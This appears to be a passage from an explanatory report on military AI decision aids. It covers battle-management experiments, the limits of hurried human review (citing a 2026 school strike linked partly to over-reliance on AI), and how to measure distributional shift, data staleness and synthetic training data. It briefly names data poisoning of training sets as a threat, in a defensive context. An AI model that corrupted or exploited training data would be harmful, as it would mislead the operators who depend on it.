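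A third experiment took place in September 2025, according to a caption in the 505th Command and Control Wing's *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. This time the software planned whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and risk. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tools' options were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable. This compares the best software with human performance in general, so the typical gap may be smaller. Still, these results give little support for having people draft every option themselves.

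By the standards of the 2021 study, these are mostly measures of performance, and they don't show whether missions would go better. They also come from the organizations promoting the program. The weapon-matching test started with an identified target, so it could not show what happens when the identification is wrong.

### Whether human review is a real check

Mistaken or outdated information about a target can matter more than the choice of weapon. In 2026, during the U.S.-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing U.S. officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose AI-enabled Maven system the U.S. military used in the campaign, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's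 *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so AI's role, if any, remains unsettled.

Claude expects to need a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to confirm that options are viable. One objection is that review uses up the time the software saves. For the ten options in the second DASH experiment, a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for an unaided crew. At two minutes each, the assisted crew would be slower.

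Another objection is that a hurried reviewer may approve whatever appears on the screen. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with 30 seconds per question often followed a chatbot's wrong answers. Some of the experts on the panel that Walsh and colleagues convened wanted developers to verify systems for fast-moving operations in advance, because people would have little time to check the output. Several also doubted that explanations would be practical when a decision had to be quick.

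These objections are strong against asking a person to check everything at the last moment, but weaker against human review in general, because much of the checking can happen earlier or automatically. A simple written rule could reject infrared weapons in heavy cloud before anyone sees the option. The reviewer could then spend three minutes on the best three options, including some time checking whether the target still matches the records. That check needs a different source from the one the software used, since a reviewer looking at the same old image would probably repeat the mistake.

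In 2025, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, studied AI decision aids for commanders and recommended safeguards that also begin before an operation. Commanders would decide when, where and under what conditions their units may use a tool. Operators would train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam. Units would go through regular certification, and a designated officer would record the tool's flaws and its users' mistakes.

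CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target and return, and a reviewer gains little by repeating the calculation. The enemy's response is much less certain, and a model has less data to learn it from. Reviewers with only a few minutes should spend them on predictions about people.

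## Checking whether a model's data still fit the world

An AI system can pass every test before the Air Force adopts it and still get worse afterward, because the world changes while the system's training data stay the same. RAND examined this limit in its 2024 series for warfighters, after the Air Force asked it to look broadly at what AI cannot do. Menthe led the summary and co-wrote the volumes on cybersecurity and wargames, but not those on predicting equipment failures and planning missions. According to RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, the four areas illustrate different kinds of limits. Data cause problems in several of them, but not always for the same reason.

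### Distributional shift in cybersecurity

In the cybersecurity volume, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied two common tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware, or harmful software, from the features of a file. Intrusion detection software examines features of each connection, such as its length and the amount of data sent, and flags connections that look like attacks. Both tasks depend on patterns that keep changing. An office that starts holding video meetings produces new kinds of ordinary traffic, and attackers rewrite their programs partly to escape detection.

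Distributional shift is a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained and tested on. Steier and colleagues found it in standard datasets for both tasks, though it is easier to detect in some than in others.

Shift does the most damage to a brittle model, which works well on familiar inputs but fails sharply on different ones. A malware detector might catch nearly every program built with a certain tool by recognizing a piece of code the tool leaves behind. If attackers switch tools, their new programs will lack that code, and the detector may miss almost all of them. Labeling the old samples carefully would not have prevented this, so Steier and colleagues treat the age of the data as important, along with its quality.

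### Measuring how fast data go stale

The team recommends a dataset segmentation test for any AI-based cybersecurity system. The tester sorts the records by date, trains the model on an older segment and tests it on newer ones. The fall in performance over time gives a decay rate, which the tester can use to estimate the system's shelf life, or how long the organization can use it before retraining it completely.

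Suppose a new detector is 95 percent accurate and loses 1.5 percentage points a month. If the organization will not accept less than 86 percent, the detector's shelf life is (95 − 86) / 1.5, or six months. With a minimum of 90 percent, it would be a little over three months, so shelf life depends on the accuracy the organization will accept as well as on the data.

A common way of testing hides this decline. Developers mix records from all dates and set aside a random portion for the test, so the training data include examples from the same weeks as the test data. The score is then a poor guide to how the model will perform next month. McFadden and colleagues (2024) describe Tesseract, a tool that avoids this problem, using malware as their example. It requires a date for every sample, keeps training and testing in time order, and divides the test samples into separate periods. For network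 traffic, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from records covering ten years to test detectors that look for unusual traffic without learning from labeled attacks.

A single decay rate can still mislead, because accuracy may hold steady for months and then drop within a week when a new attack spreads. Repeating the test from several starting dates shows how much the rate varies. If it varies from 1 to 3 points a month, the shelf life in the example is between three and nine months, and a cautious organization would plan for three.

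Accuracy is also a weak measure when attacks are rare. If one connection in 100 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99 percent accurate. Testers should track missed attacks and false alarms separately.

### Comparing old and new records directly

A segmentation test needs labels showing which of the newer records were attacks. As an additional check, Steier and colleagues recommend statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the records themselves and needs no labels.

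The standard test looks at one feature at a time. For every value *x*, the tester calculates the share of old records at or below *x*, and the same share for the new records. These running shares are the two cumulative distributions, F_old and F_new. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, *D*, is the largest gap between them:

*D* = max |F_old(*x*) − F_new(*x*)|

Suppose a team compares the lengths of 200 old and 200 new connections. The gap is largest at two seconds, where 60 percent of the old connections but only 40 percent of the new ones had lasted that long or less, so *D* is 0.20. For samples of *n* and *m* records, the usual 5 percent threshold is about 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / *nm*), which here is 1.36 × √(400 / 40,000), or 0.136. If nothing had changed, a gap above that threshold would appear in about one comparison in 20. Because 0.20 is above the threshold, the team has good evidence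 that connection lengths have changed.

The threshold falls sharply as the number of records grows. With 20 old and 20 new connections, it would be about 0.43, too high for the same gap to count as a shift. With 200,000 of each, it would be about 0.004, so even a trivial difference would count. The team should therefore look at the size of the gap as well as whether it crosses the threshold.

Even a large shift may not lower accuracy. For example, new backup software might make an office's connections longer, but the detector may rely mainly on failed logins. Accuracy can also fall while *D* stays near zero. If attackers take over a remote-access program that administrators use every day, the traffic may look the same even though some of its connections are now attacks.

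*When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (2026) supports this caution with an experiment that left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data. Performance fell substantially for the family hardest to separate from harmless traffic, not for the family that differed most from the other attacks. A very unusual attack can be easy to catch, so the amount of change in the data does not reliably predict how much performance will fall.

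Testing one feature at a time can also miss a change in how features combine. VentureBeat's *Five signs data drift is already undermining your security models* gives the example of traffic volume and packet size, which may rise and fall together in normal use. Suppose half the connections in the training data carry heavy traffic in large packets and half carry light traffic in small packets, but later the heavy traffic comes in small packets and the light traffic in large ones. Half the connections still carry heavy traffic and half still use large packets, so *D* is zero for both features, even though every connection now has a combination that never occurred in the training data.

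Software packages for checking data offer ways around this. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* explains that some of the package's tests examine each feature separately and others compare the features jointly. Testing 20 features separately at the 5 percent level would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed, so DataEval combines the results across features.

All these checks concern the data, which are only one source of error. *Artificial Intelligence and War*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, traces AI errors to flaws in the training data, the algorithm, or the user's interpretation of the result. Teaching analysts to anticipate errors, as Warren and colleagues advise, helps with misinterpretation. Press reports blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, which is a separate problem because even a recently trained model can be working from an old record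 of a building.

### Why the data run short

A team can discard old data that mislead a model, but Steier and colleagues point out that if only recent data are useful, the model has less to learn from, which limits how well it can perform.

Suppose an organization collects 1,000 labeled malware samples a month. After five years it has 60,000, but if only the last six months are useful, it can use just 6,000. A type of malware that makes up one sample in 500 appears 120 times in the full collection and only 12 times in the recent part. The organization can look for a compromise between many outdated examples and a few current ones by adding older months one at a time and checking whether accuracy on the newest records rises or falls.

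The maintenance volume describes a shortage with a different cause. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) studied the packages of spare parts meant to keep a flying unit self-sufficient for 30 days. They used data from the A-10C attack aircraft to compare machine learning with the Air Force's existing method, which assumes a probability distribution for failures. Machine learning made better predictions and was much more cost-effective, although the existing method came quite close when it was updated with data.

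They advised against using AI for the larger problem of deciding which parts to send from which depot to which base. Splitting the failures among depots and bases would leave too few in each group for an algorithm to learn anything useful. If a pump fails 120 times a year across 30 bases, for example, each base averages only four failures a year. The Air Force can avoid this by pooling the records, provided the pump fails for similar reasons everywhere. Pooling does not solve the cybersecurity problem, because the extra records are the outdated ones.

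Even when maintenance records are pooled, staff have to extract them by hand through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and then clean them. Zhang and colleagues therefore made their other recommendations conditional on a better data pipeline.

War is a harder problem because the data come from peacetime. The team could not tell whether spare-parts packages based on them would be adequate in wartime, and AI cannot make up for the missing wartime records or estimate truly rare failures. A segmentation test would not reveal this weakness, since a model trained on one peaceful year could do well on the next. For parts that rarely fail, the team suggested adjusting the model to predict too many failures rather than too few. Regular retraining could help the model adapt once a war began.

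Many wargames are about conflicts that have never happened, so there are no real outcomes to check the software against. RAND's wargames volume was a response to excitement over AI's progress at playing games. It assesses the limits of AI in wargaming and where future investment could make AI productive.

In *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (Defense One, 2025), gaming researchers at RAND returned to the subject with a framework for deciding when to use language models, which they still considered untrustworthy. The proposed uses they had heard ranged from producing materials for a game run by people to imitating real decision-makers. The first use is safer because organizers can correct a faulty briefing before the game starts, but they can't easily confirm that a simulated foreign leader behaves as the real one would. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a better model still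 doesn't provide the missing real-world outcomes needed to check the simulation.

In mission planning, software can practice in a simulator as often as developers like. Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) used a simulator to plan routes through enemy air defenses. They concluded that AI typically performs worse than standard optimization but can respond better when conditions change. They recommended using it to reroute uncrewed aircraft quickly, with operators reviewing the results. Simulated practice largely removes the shortage of examples, but a route that works in the simulator may still fail against a defense that it represents badly.

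### Artificial images for target recognition

Developers can also use simulation to make training images. RAND's *Operationally Relevant Artificial Training for Machine Learning* (2020), which Menthe co-wrote, concerns automated target recognition, in which software finds and identifies military targets in images. Collecting enough high-quality labeled images is a major obstacle, so the team explored whether developers could train object detectors on realistic, high-resolution artificial images instead.

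Mital, Malzard and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the U.S. Army's research laboratory later measured how much such images can add, in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). They used nighttime infrared video of eight types of vehicle. To create a distributional shift, they trained a detector on vehicles seen from some angles and tested it on angles roughly 90 degrees away. They then used a video game engine to produce artificial images that included the missing angles.

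| Training images | Detection score |
|---|---|
| 9,000 real images | 90.0% |
| Real images plus 9,000 artificial ones | 94.6% |
| Same, with one vehicle made more realistic | 95.7% |
| Same, with another vehicle made less realistic | 95.7% |
| Same, with both changes | 96.1% |

The score, called mean average precision, falls when the detector misses vehicles, mislabels them or raises false alarms.

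To choose the changes, the team mapped which parts of an image most influenced the detector's answer. The detector sometimes mistook an SUV for a BTR-70, a Soviet-designed armored personnel carrier, because the SUV's warm hood appeared where the BTR-70's hot exhaust would be. Giving the artificial SUV a more realistic surface cut these mistakes from 57 to 24. But more realistic images are not always better for training. The detector also confused the BTR-70 with the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle with a hot engine panel at the back, so the team made the panel much darker than it is in reality to make the detector rely on it less.

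The 4.6-point gain from the first artificial images is good evidence that they can fill a known gap. But the team knew which angles were missing and had 3D models of all eight vehicles, and that may not be possible for an enemy's new vehicle. The further 1.5-point gain is less certain because the team examined test images while deciding what to change, so some of it may be specific to that test. The adjustments also took considerable time and expertise.

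### Pretrained models and frequent updates

A pretrained model has already learned general visual patterns from many images, so developers need fewer examples of a particular target, though they still need some. Systematic, a defense software company, tested detectors built on DINOv2, a pretrained image model. A detector trained on only 21 real images found 20 percent of the targets in 320 test images. Adding 420 artificial training images raised this to 41 percent. The company concluded that the value of artificial images depends on how much real data a developer already has.

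This experiment doesn't settle what the largest models of 2026 could do. Broader training should make fewer inputs unfamiliar, which would help with snow or an unusual viewing angle. It helps less with malware that attackers wrote after developers collected the training data.

Simulated data also have to resemble real data, which is hard to check when real data are scarce. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024), at the Dutch research organization TNO, list scarce historical and threat data among the difficulties that make simulation attractive to the military.

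Frequent updating is the most direct remedy for stale data, but it requires new labels. The researchers in the 2026 intrusion study made their detector's probabilities more reliable after a shift by adjusting them to match how often the detector was right. This recalibration required labeled records from the changed network and offered no assurance against attacks that remained entirely unseen.

Time spent labeling also uses up part of a model's shelf life. If staff need two months to label new records, retrain the model and approve it, the detector in the earlier example enters use at 92 percent accuracy instead of 95 and has four months left instead of six. Steier and colleagues aimed their advice mainly at larger organizations, such as headquarters, with the computing power to update their systems regularly.

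Each update also gives an attacker another chance to plant misleading records. In May 2025, U.S. security agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued guidance on protecting AI data. According to OR Manager's *Federal agencies urge organizations to fortify AI data security across system lifecycles* (2025), the guidance lists as risks both data drift, another name for this kind of change over time, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. An organization that retrains every month should check where the new records came from and test the updated model on known attacks before replacing the old one.
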